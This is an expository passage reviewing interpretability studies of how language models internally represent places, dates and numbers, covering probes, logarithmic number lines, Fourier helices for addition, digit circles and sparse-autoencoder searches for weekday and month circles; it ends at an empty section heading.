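Barenholtz made the test harder by withholding whole continents from the probe's training data. For Llama 2 7B, *R*² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. With the Americas withheld, half the predicted longitudes were wrong by more than 152 degrees. The test is severe because a probe trained without the Americas has seen very few places far west of Greenwich and has to extrapolate.

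The difference between filling a gap and extrapolating is clearer with dates. When Barenholtz withheld everyone who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years, about the same as the 101 years under a random split. The error was 337 years when the withheld people had died after 1814, and 509 years when they had died before 1151.

To check for detail within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated what was left. For Llama 2 7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For dates within centuries, it was only 0.12.

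The figures for places understate what the activations contain. Only 3–4% of the variation in coordinates lies within countries, so a probe that minimises total error gains little by fitting that part. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe could not locate places on the globe (*R*² of about 0.01), but within countries its predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and true longitude at 0.53. So Llama 2 7B has some information about where a place is within its country. The same procedure on dates gave a correlation of only 0.13 within centuries.

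Another way to stop a probe from learning the layout of countries is to give it far fewer labels. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used only a few pairs of opposite examples, such as an early and a late speech. They worked with commercial embedding models. Subtracting the vector of one example in a pair from the vector of the other gives a direction, and the sum of these directions is the axis:

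$$d = \sum_{(p_1,p_2)} (p_1 - p_2)$$

The score of any other text is the cosine similarity between its vector and this axis. With three pairs of State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, scores from voyage-lite-01 put the speeches in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79. The correlation was 0.59 for ada-002, an older OpenAI model. With two pairs of places, scores from Google's text-embedding-004 correlated at 0.94 with the true longitudes of well-known places and at 0.80 with their latitudes.

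Two pairs of places are too few to determine where every country falls on an axis, so most of this order must already exist in the embeddings. Factors other than geography also affect it. The Statue of Liberty, for example, landed far from New York, and Feuerstein and colleagues suspect that its many replicas or the common words in its name are the reason.

They also averaged the embeddings of each day's world news from May 2020 to October 2025. An axis defined by example dates ordered the dates between those examples well but was unreliable for earlier or later dates. They conclude that the axis tracks how the news changed during a particular period and is not a general direction for time.

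Longitude is hard to fit to a straight axis because it forms a loop. Feuerstein and colleagues split the most-viewed cities in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset into three arcs. The arc from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan gave a τ of 0.85, although longitude jumps from +180 to −180 degrees on the way. They take this as a hint that the embeddings represent longitude as a circle. But good order along three separate arcs does not show that the arcs join into a circle, and the middle arc, from Budapest to Tokyo, had a τ of only 0.45.

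### Maps from word statistics

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered a crude map of the United States from newspapers long before large language models existed. They took samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. They then applied latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, even if they never occur together.

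They calculated the similarity between each pair of 50 large cities and used multi-dimensional scaling to turn these similarities into a two-dimensional map. For the *Wall Street Journal*, one axis of the map correlated at 0.61 with longitude and the other at 0.32 with latitude. For the other two newspapers, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.44. A simpler count of which city names appear near each other gave similar results.

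This map is much less accurate than Llama 2's, but Louwerse and Zwaan built it without coordinates, which they used only to check the result. As with the symmetries of the week, a table of similarities does not determine the map's orientation. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) describes this as a limitation of the earlier maps, which could not distinguish north from south or east from west.

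Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work but considered its correlations weak and its samples of a few hundred cities at most too small. They did not try word vectors on their own datasets. Barenholtz did, using static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. The simplest baseline averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each name. A stronger one used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors. These are the results for names that have such a vector:

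| Source of the vectors | *R*², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | *R*², year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

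The article vectors have two advantages over Llama 2. Each vector is already tied to the right place, such as a particular Paris, while Llama 2 must work out which one is meant from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Even so, their results show that fixed word associations are enough to reach an *R*² of about 0.8. The language models' advantage is clearer when error is measured in kilometres. Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same *R*² on places, but Pythia's median error is half as large.

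Barenholtz also looked for the words that carry this signal. Names of places further east had GloVe vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. None of these words gives a location, but the similarity of some words to place names correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

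These results mean that a good linear map is weak evidence that a language model has learned more about geography than which words go together. They don't count against the model having a map, because word associations can themselves be arranged like one. Under certain assumptions, coordinates can be proved to be linearly decodable from co-occurrence statistics. The most promising evidence for something more is the position of places within their countries. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the GloVe vectors could predict beyond country, the correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Richer word statistics might account for more of these correlations.

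### Does the model use the map?

A neuron in a language model responds to one direction in the activations and writes its output along another. To check whether the model uses what their probes detect, Gurnee and Tegmark also searched for neurons with either direction close to a probe's. They found several that track location or date fairly well on their own. This is useful evidence because the model formed these neurons without being given coordinates as labels.

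They then set one such "time neuron" in Llama 2 7B to different values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". Changing this neuron's value was enough to change the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. In another test, they set single neurons to zero and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one "space neuron", the missing word was "Europe" in five of the ten, including one that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. That neuron clearly matters for geography, but a neuron that detects European places would produce the same list as one that measures a coordinate.

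In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited whole activations in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They first ran an RSA comparison. For each country, they ranked the other countries by distance in the model and by distance on the globe. The two rankings agreed only slightly (average τ of about 0.2), and Chen and colleagues do not consider the result conclusive.

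Their probes did better, especially when they changed the loss. An ordinary squared error treats 179° east and 179° west as 358 degrees apart, although on the equator they are only about 220 kilometres from each other. Chen and colleagues minimised the distance over the Earth's surface instead. For latitudes φ and longitudes λ on a globe of radius *r*, this distance is

$$D = 2r\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_1-\varphi_2}{2}+\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{2}}$$

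The new loss produced a map from GPT-Neo's activations on which China and Japan no longer overlapped. This improvement fits the later finding that a sphere describes cities better than a flat map. Nonlinear probes clearly outperformed linear ones on GPT-Neo, unlike on Llama 2.

For the interventions, Chen and colleagues calculated which change to a city's activation would move the probe's prediction closer to the true location, and took many small steps in that direction. They tested the effect on a separate classifier trained to name the country from the model's last layer. Its accuracy rose as the activations moved towards the true locations and fell as they moved away, while random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the answer.

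The more important test checked the word GPT-Neo itself predicted after "[city] is located in the country of". Moving the activations towards the true locations raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best.

The large drop may have another cause, since repeated steps away from the right answer can push an activation far outside its normal range, where the model may fail for reasons unrelated to geography. A random change of the same size would help to rule this out, but they report such a control only for the classifier. The gains are also hard to interpret because the edits used each city's true coordinates, which gave the model information about the answer. Finally, if the probe's latitude direction is a weighted sum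 of country directions, moving along it changes the country whether or not the model has a map. The experiment supports a causal link between these directions and the model's answers about countries, but doesn't establish that the model uses coordinates.

### How models space the years

A timeline can have the right order without even spacing. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, studied the spacing by asking 12 models to rate the similarity of two years from 0 to 1, for every pair of years between 1525 and 2524. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, six sizes of Qwen2.5 and four of Llama 3. Li and colleagues subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance and compared it with three formulas. One counts the edits needed to turn one year's digits into the other's. The other two use logarithms:

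$$d_{\log}(i,j)=\big|\log i-\log j\big|$$

$$d_{\mathrm{ref}}(i,j)=\big|\log|R-i|\mp\log|R-j|\big|$$

The first formula treats years as ordinary numbers, with larger numbers closer together. The second measures each year's distance from a reference year *R*. It subtracts the logarithms of the two distances if both years are on the same side of *R* and adds them if they are on opposite sides. With *R* = 2025, the second formula makes the step from 1990 to 2000 about 14 times as long as the step from 1600 to 1610, while the first makes it slightly shorter.

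In most models, the reference formula predicted the ratings best. When the prompt said "number" instead of "year", the plain logarithm usually predicted them best. The models therefore treat 1874 differently as a year than as a number. Predicting the ratings best does not make the reference formula an accurate description of the timeline. It adds logarithms when two years fall on opposite sides of the reference year, so it puts 2015 and 2035 as far apart as 1525 and 2020.

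Li and colleagues fixed *R* at 2025 for all the models because they thought that fitting it would mix the effect of time with those of spelling and number. In a separate analysis, they estimated *R* by finding where neighbouring years were least similar. The estimate was relatively clear for five models: 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini, 2012 and 2020 for two sizes of Qwen, and 2024 for GPT-4o.

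Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each distance from the activation at the end of the prompt. The pattern differed between model families:

- **Llama.** The two smallest models mainly encoded the plain logarithmic distance. In the 8B and 70B models, the reference distance caught up with it by the final layers.
- **Qwen.** The plain logarithmic distance was easiest to decode in early layers. The reference distance rose in the middle layers and peaked late, while the score for the plain logarithm dropped sharply.

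They describe this as a progression from numerical value to a sense of time. But by the final layers the model is about to output its rating, and the ratings follow the reference formula, so a probe there may be detecting the prepared answer instead of a timeline the model used to reach it.

Li and colleagues call the reference year a "subjective" present. The uneven spacing could also come from the training text, which contains many distinct events for recent years, fewer for the distant past and almost none for the future. Li and colleagues found support for this in three embedding models, where years in the distant past and future formed dense clusters. Because embedding models are also neural networks, this test cannot fully separate the effect of the text from that of the network. Still, an unusually well-documented stretch of years would be enough to produce the wider spacing of recent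 dates that Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2, even if the model had no notion of "now".

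## How are numbers arranged inside a language model?

A number belongs to several structures at once. For example, 20 comes straight after 19 but ends in the same digit as 90. Before comparing distances, a researcher has to decide which relation to test, because each one puts different numbers close together:

| Structure | 19 and 20 | 20 and 90 | 19 and 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered line (difference) | 1 | 70 | 71 |
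| Compressed line (difference of natural logarithms) | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| Cycle of the last digit (steps) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spelling (characters to insert, delete or replace) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

On both the ordered line and the compressed line, 20 is much closer to 19 than to 90, but it is closer to 90 when numbers are compared by last digit or by spelling. The numbers 1 and 9 are closer together than 20 and 90 on the ordered line, but further apart on the compressed line (2.20 against 1.50). Language models show signs of all four structures.

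### A line that compresses large numbers

Young children tend to place numbers on a line logarithmically, with as much room between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for the same spacing in six language models. Their prompts had the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", with numbers in place of the letters, so that a model would complete the prompt by repeating the last number. The numbers came from 1 to 20 and from narrow ranges around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. The researchers recorded the activation at the final equals sign and used PCA to project all the activations onto a single direction.

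To measure compression, they averaged the positions within each range and fitted the gaps between successive averages with the formula *αβⁱ*, where *i* is the index of the range. Evenly spaced numbers would give a *β* of 10, because each gap between powers of ten is ten times the one before. Logarithmic spacing would make all the gaps equal, giving a *β* of 1, and a value below 1 means even stronger compression.

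| Model | Rank correlation with true order (PCA) | *β*, numbers (PCA) | *β*, numbers (PLS) | *β*, letter strings (PCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 1.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.47 |

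With PCA, every model's spacing was close to logarithmic or more compressed than that, although the value for Llama 3.1 8B means little because its numbers were not in order. Partial least squares (PLS), which also finds a single direction but uses the numbers as labels, gave less compression in every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that the labels bias the projection towards even spacing and hide the model's own geometry.

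The last column comes from a control with random letter strings that matched the numbers in length. These strings also gave a *β* below 1 in five of the six models, and in Pythia and Mistral they lay almost in order of length (rank correlation 0.89). Because the ranges of numbers are at successive powers of ten, larger numbers also have more digits, so part of the apparent number line could reflect length. The main difference is that one direction captured 31–60% of the variation among numbers but only 16–24% among letter strings.

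*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), which controlled better for length, also found compression. Cacioli preregistered his hypotheses and used RSA on 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the model's distances had a rank correlation of 0.93–0.96 with logarithmic distances and 0.51–0.69 with plain differences. Logarithmic distances fit best in all 16 of the later layers he tested, in both Llama and Mistral 7B. They accounted for 55–63% of the variation in the model's distances on their own, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. Cacioli notes that any smooth compression would produce similar correlations, so the result does not show that the compression is specifically logarithmic.

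The arrangement a study finds also depends on the range of numbers it tests. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, position along the main direction of variation changes almost linearly with the number from 0 to 99. When the sample extends to 360, this pattern breaks sharply at 100, as if three-digit numbers were represented separately. A study of two-digit numbers could therefore find even spacing while one that spans several powers of ten finds compression, and both could be correct.

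Whether models use the compressed line is less clear. Cacioli asked models to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", then moved their activations along the direction that encoded size. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the answers about four times as much as moving along random directions, although the average shift was under three percentage points. In a later layer, where the arrangement of numbers was closest to logarithmic, moving along the size direction had hardly more effect than moving along a random one. The later layers may still use size in a way that a single direction does not capture.

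### The number helix

The break at 100 comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, who studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They listed GPT-J's activations in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each possible period. The activations repeated most strongly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. (The peak at 2 appeared in a sample of 360 numbers but not in one of 361, so they treated this analysis as preliminary.)

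A pair of directions that encodes a number as an angle, repeating with a fixed period, is called a Fourier feature. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined four of them with a straight line. They modelled the activation *h* of a number *a* as

$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big]$$

*B*(*a*) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number. *C* is a matrix, fitted by linear regression, that sets the direction and size of each value's contribution to the activation. A line combined with one circle makes a spiral, or helix, so the researchers call the full shape a generalised helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because its component was large and partly because we count in base ten.

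The encoding of 19 starts with 19 itself. On the circle with period 10, it is nine tenths of the way round, at 324 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The other circles work in the same way:

| Component | 19 | 20 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 19 | 20 | 90 |
| Period 2 (cosine, sine) | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Period 5 | 0.31, −0.95 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Period 10 | 0.81, −0.59 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
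| Period 100 | 0.37, 0.93 | 0.31, 0.95 | 0.81, −0.59 |

The numbers 20 and 90 share the same position on each of the three circles with short periods, but they are far apart on the line and on the circle with period 100. The numbers 19 and 20 are close together on the line and on the circle with period 100, but clearly separated on the short-period circles taken together. Which pair is closer overall depends on *C*. If all four circles had a radius of 1 and the line were left out, the distance would be 2.40 between 19 and 20 but only 1.62 between 20 and 90. In GPT-J, the longer periods generally have larger circles, which favours placing numerically close numbers near each other.

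To test whether the model uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran an addition with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's version of the right one. They measured how much this raised the model's raw score for the correct answer. For comparison, they patched in the real activation, its first nine principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms. These are the largest increases in any layer of GPT-J:

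| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the effect of the real activation. The circles without the line did almost as well (6.83), so most of the useful information is periodic. The helix did worse than the principal components on the last three tasks, which suggests that the activations contain structure that the helix doesn't capture.

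Two controls make it unlikely that the formula fits only because it is flexible enough to fit anything. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect when patched in, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers still outperformed the principal components on the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark also withheld every number ending in 3 and fitted the circle of period 100 to the others. The withheld numbers fell roughly in their correct positions on the circle, with 93 between 89 and 95.

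Addition on a circle is a rotation, because the angle of *a* + *b* is the sum of the angles of *a* and *b*. Kantamneni and Tegmark found layers in GPT-J that turn the helices of the two numbers into a helix for the sum, but could not determine how. The helix for the sum explained Llama's activations less well, so Llama may also use another method.

They suggest that circles make addition more reliable than a line would. When they added numbers using the best straight line through GPT-J's activations, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 were correct, although the line fitted almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.997). GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Its mistakes also fit the use of circles, since 46% of its wrong numerical answers were ten too low and 28% were ten too high, and numbers ten apart occupy the same point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10.

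### Digits instead of values

A model that stored each digit separately could also make errors of exactly ten, by getting one digit wrong. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. They also asked the model for the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. Its accuracy was 92% when the hundreds digit differed, 97% for tens and 94% for units. If the model represented numbers on a number line, it should have detected a difference in the hundreds far more easily than one in the units.

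They then trained probes to place each digit of a number on its own circle. The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. In base 10, they recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was at most 20%. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. Mistral splits numbers into single digits before processing them, but Llama has one token for each number up to 999, so Llama's digit code cannot simply be copied from its tokens.

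Levy and Geva intervened by moving an activation to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should add five to that digit modulo 10 and turn 375 into 325, for example. They did this in an early layer while Llama completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". The output was exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and close to it in about half. A comparable edit along a linear direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact success means that the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

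The digit circles and the helix both contain the cycle of the last digit, but they differ on the tens. The helix's circle of period 100 puts 20 and 29 almost a tenth of a turn apart, while a circle for the tens digit puts them at the same point. Neither study compared the two descriptions directly.

### Do different models converge on the same code?

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, models that do not use the standard transformer architecture, and older word vectors such as GloVe. The same periods appear when each number is represented only by how often it occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

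A peak is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division by 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger.

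A short formula explains how this can happen. Take the numbers from 0 to *N* − 1 and group them by their remainder *r* when divided by *T*. Let *μᵣ* be the average vector of each group and *μ* the average of all the numbers. The total strength of the peaks belonging to period *T* is then

$$\Phi_T = \frac{N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r-\mu\rVert^2$$

The formula contains only averages, so its value is large when the groups have different centres, even if the numbers within each group are so scattered that the groups overlap and no probe can separate them. This happened in the LSTM. A peak is necessary for a linear code of remainders but does not guarantee one.

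Models can converge in the stronger sense. Fu and colleagues report that probes recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. In the models they trained themselves, whether this happened depended on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm.

### Numbers as strings

Digits have an order within a numeral, so two numbers can also be close in spelling. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was the edit distance between the numerals, as in the last row of the opening table. The other was numerical:

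$$d(x,y)=1-e^{-|\log x-\log y|}=1-\frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}$$

This distance depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, apart from a tiny constant added to each so that the formula also works for 0. It is 0.05 for 19 and 20, and 0.78 for 20 and 90.

On average across the models, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The separate shares add up to more than the joint one because numbers with similar spellings often have similar values. Measuring numerical distance by the difference between two numbers instead of their ratio lowered the joint figure to 57%, which is further evidence for compression. The share explained by edit distance rose to 31% when Marjieh and colleagues used programming notation to mark the numbers in the prompt as strings, and fell to 16% when they marked them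 as integers.

These measurements cover only answers, so the researchers also trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict numerical distance and edit distance. The numerical probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. Some of the correlation with edit distance is unavoidable because the two distances are related.

In a more practical test, the models had to replace a compound with a concentration of 785 parts per million by choosing between test tubes at 685 and 791. The smaller Llama model chose the tube with the similar spelling in 37% of such problems, and the larger one in 11%. GPT-4o did so in only 0.02%, even though edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation in its similarity ratings. A model can reasonably interpret a question about how similar two numbers are as including their digits, so it may rate numbers partly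 by spelling and still compare quantities correctly.

### Counting without numerals

A model can also track a quantity that never appears as a numeral in its input. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Suppose each line can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51, which does not. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute their lengths and add them up.

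A linear probe can predict a number accurately even when a model doesn't arrange numbers along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation, yet a linear probe predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985. A method similar to a sparse autoencoder found ten directions that each responded to a limited range of counts. The ranges widened as the counts increased, much as large numbers are less distinct on a compressed number line.

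Removing the six-dimensional subspace mainly made the model worse at predicting line breaks. Replacing the part of an activation that encoded 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line. These interventions show that the model uses the subspace. The curve matters because of how the model compares two counts.

To detect the end of a line, the model compares the current count, *i*, with the width of earlier lines, *k*, which it stores at the line-break tokens. The comparison takes place in attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. A head multiplies the two activations by learned matrices and takes the inner product of the results. If *i* and *k* were single numbers on a line, this product would only grow as they grew, and would not peak when the two were close. On a circle, with *i* at angle *θᵢ* and *k* at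 angle *θₖ*, a head could rotate one of them by a fixed angle *ε* to obtain

$$\cos(\theta_k-\theta_i-\varepsilon)$$

This is largest when the width exceeds the count by a particular amount. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the heads use the same property. Before the transformation, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count, so the head responds when the line is nearly full.

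One head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so a single head is not precise enough. The model combines several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish all the values in the relevant range. Near the final layers, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't.

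### What a search for a number line would find

A researcher who used only a number line as the target would find one in most of these models. A logarithmic line would often match better. Unlike an evenly spaced line, it would also let the researcher tell the small end from the large end, because its gaps shrink as the numbers grow.

Even when the fit is good, the same search could miss almost everything that GPT-J uses for addition, and it would not reveal that Claude's count lies on a curve. Cacioli planned to look for periodic structure only if his lines fitted poorly, and they never did. His sample could hardly have revealed the cycle of the last digit anyway, because 16 of its 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in zero. A search with SMDS can also miss such structure, since none of the seven shapes that Tiblias and colleagues compared is a helix.

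Pairs of numbers on which the structures disagree are more informative. On any number line, 20 is closer to 29 than to 30, so if a model's activations put 20 closer to 30, they have some structure beyond a line. Researchers can also fit several distance tables together, as Marjieh and colleagues did with value and spelling, but they still have to propose each table. The Fourier transform requires less guesswork because it tests every period at once, and it revealed the periods 2, 5 and 10 without anyone specifying them in advance. But researchers first have to put the activations in numerical order, which requires a label for every number.

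## How were the circles of days and months found?

Most searches for time, place and number started with a concept and looked for its shape. Engels and colleagues instead searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for any structure that needs more than one dimension, then looked at what each structure represented. The structures they found included circles of weekdays and months.

Engels and colleagues were testing the idea that every concept in a language model has a single direction, along which an activation contains more or less of that concept. This idea is part of the linear representation hypothesis. It suits concepts that are either present or absent, but a cycle of seven days doesn't fit on one line. Other researchers had already found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and a helix in the vectors that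 GPT-2 uses for a token's position in the text. Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes among concepts that occur in ordinary writing.

### From activations to clusters

The search starts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For an activation *x*, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_0$$

The matrix *E* turns the activation into one number per dictionary direction, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. The columns of *D* are the directions themselves. The first term is the error of the reconstruction, and the second counts how many directions it uses. (In practice, training replaces the count with a smoother penalty.) The procedure then has five steps:

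1. **Get a dictionary.** For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used an existing SAE with about 25,000 directions at layer 7. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own on over a billion tokens, with 65,536 directions per layer.
2. **Group similar directions.** They compared directions by cosine similarity and split GPT-2's into 1,000 clusters. Mistral's dictionary was too large for the same algorithm, so they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, deleted every link with a similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters.
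3. **Reconstruct from one cluster.** They ran many activations through the SAE with every direction outside the cluster switched off, and skipped activations that used none of the cluster's directions.
4. **Project.** They used PCA to plot these partial reconstructions in two dimensions at a time.
5. **Test.** They looked at the plots or calculated two indices that measure whether the structure can be split into simpler parts.

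The second step relies on an argument about how an SAE represents a circle. Two directions are enough to span the circle's plane, but the SAE would then need both for nearly every point, which the penalty discourages. A larger dictionary can spread many directions around the circle, so that each point needs only the nearest ones. Engels and colleagues saw this when they trained SAEs with two and ten directions on an artificial circle. In another test, with two circles in separate planes and 64 directions, clustering grouped the directions by circle.

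Directions on opposite sides of a circle are not similar, but a chain of neighbours can still connect them. If seven directions are evenly spaced in the plane, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, which is above the threshold of 0.5, while directions three steps apart have a similarity of −0.90. With only five directions, neighbours would have a similarity of 0.31 and the chain would break. The method therefore works only if the dictionary's directions are spaced closely enough around the circle.

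### What counts as a single structure?

A cluster may contain several unrelated concepts whose directions happen to be similar. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues define when a structure is irreducible. They treat a feature as a function **f** that assigns a vector to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation *R* and shift **c** split it into two parts, **a** and **b**,

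$$\mathbf{f}\;\mapsto\; R\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{c}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{a}\\ \mathbf{b}\end{pmatrix}$$

that satisfy at least one of these conditions:

- **Independence.** Knowing one part gives no information about the other, so that *p*(**a**, **b**) = *p*(**a**) *p*(**b**). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- **Mixture.** Some of the inputs use only **a** and leave **b** at zero, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. Their example is the breed of a dog in a one-hot code, which gives each breed its own direction and uses one direction at a time.

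The mixture condition can be written as

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}), \qquad 0<w<1$$

where *δ*(**b**) puts all the probability at **b** = 0. Real activations are too noisy to satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts under any rotation:

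$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min_{R}\,\big[H(\mathbf{a})+H(\mathbf{b})-H(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})\big]$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is, so the expression in brackets is the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. The index would be zero if latitude and longitude were independent, which they are not quite on the real Earth because the continents have irregular shapes. For seven equally common points evenly spaced around a circle, the index is 1.95 bits. It is well above zero because, even at the best rotation, a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions. To estimate the index for real activations, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and counted points in a 40-by-40 grid at each.

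The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that a narrow band around a straight line can contain:

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f})=\max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; P\Big(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{E\big[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

(In more than two dimensions, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) Engels and colleagues set *ε* to 0.1. Suppose a one-hot code covers ten equally common dog breeds. All the breeds except poodles are at zero along the poodle direction, so the index is at least 90%. If a model stored the seven weekdays in the same way, the index would be at least 86%, but if it arranged them evenly around a circle, the index would be only 29%, because no narrow band contains more than two of the seven points.

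The definition affects what such a search can find, because a number line has only one dimension and a flat map on which latitude and longitude are independent counts as two separate features. Engels and colleagues accept this result for maps because they doubt that independent quantities belong to the same feature. Their search therefore favours cycles over most other arrangements that researchers have reported for places and numbers.

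### What the search turned up

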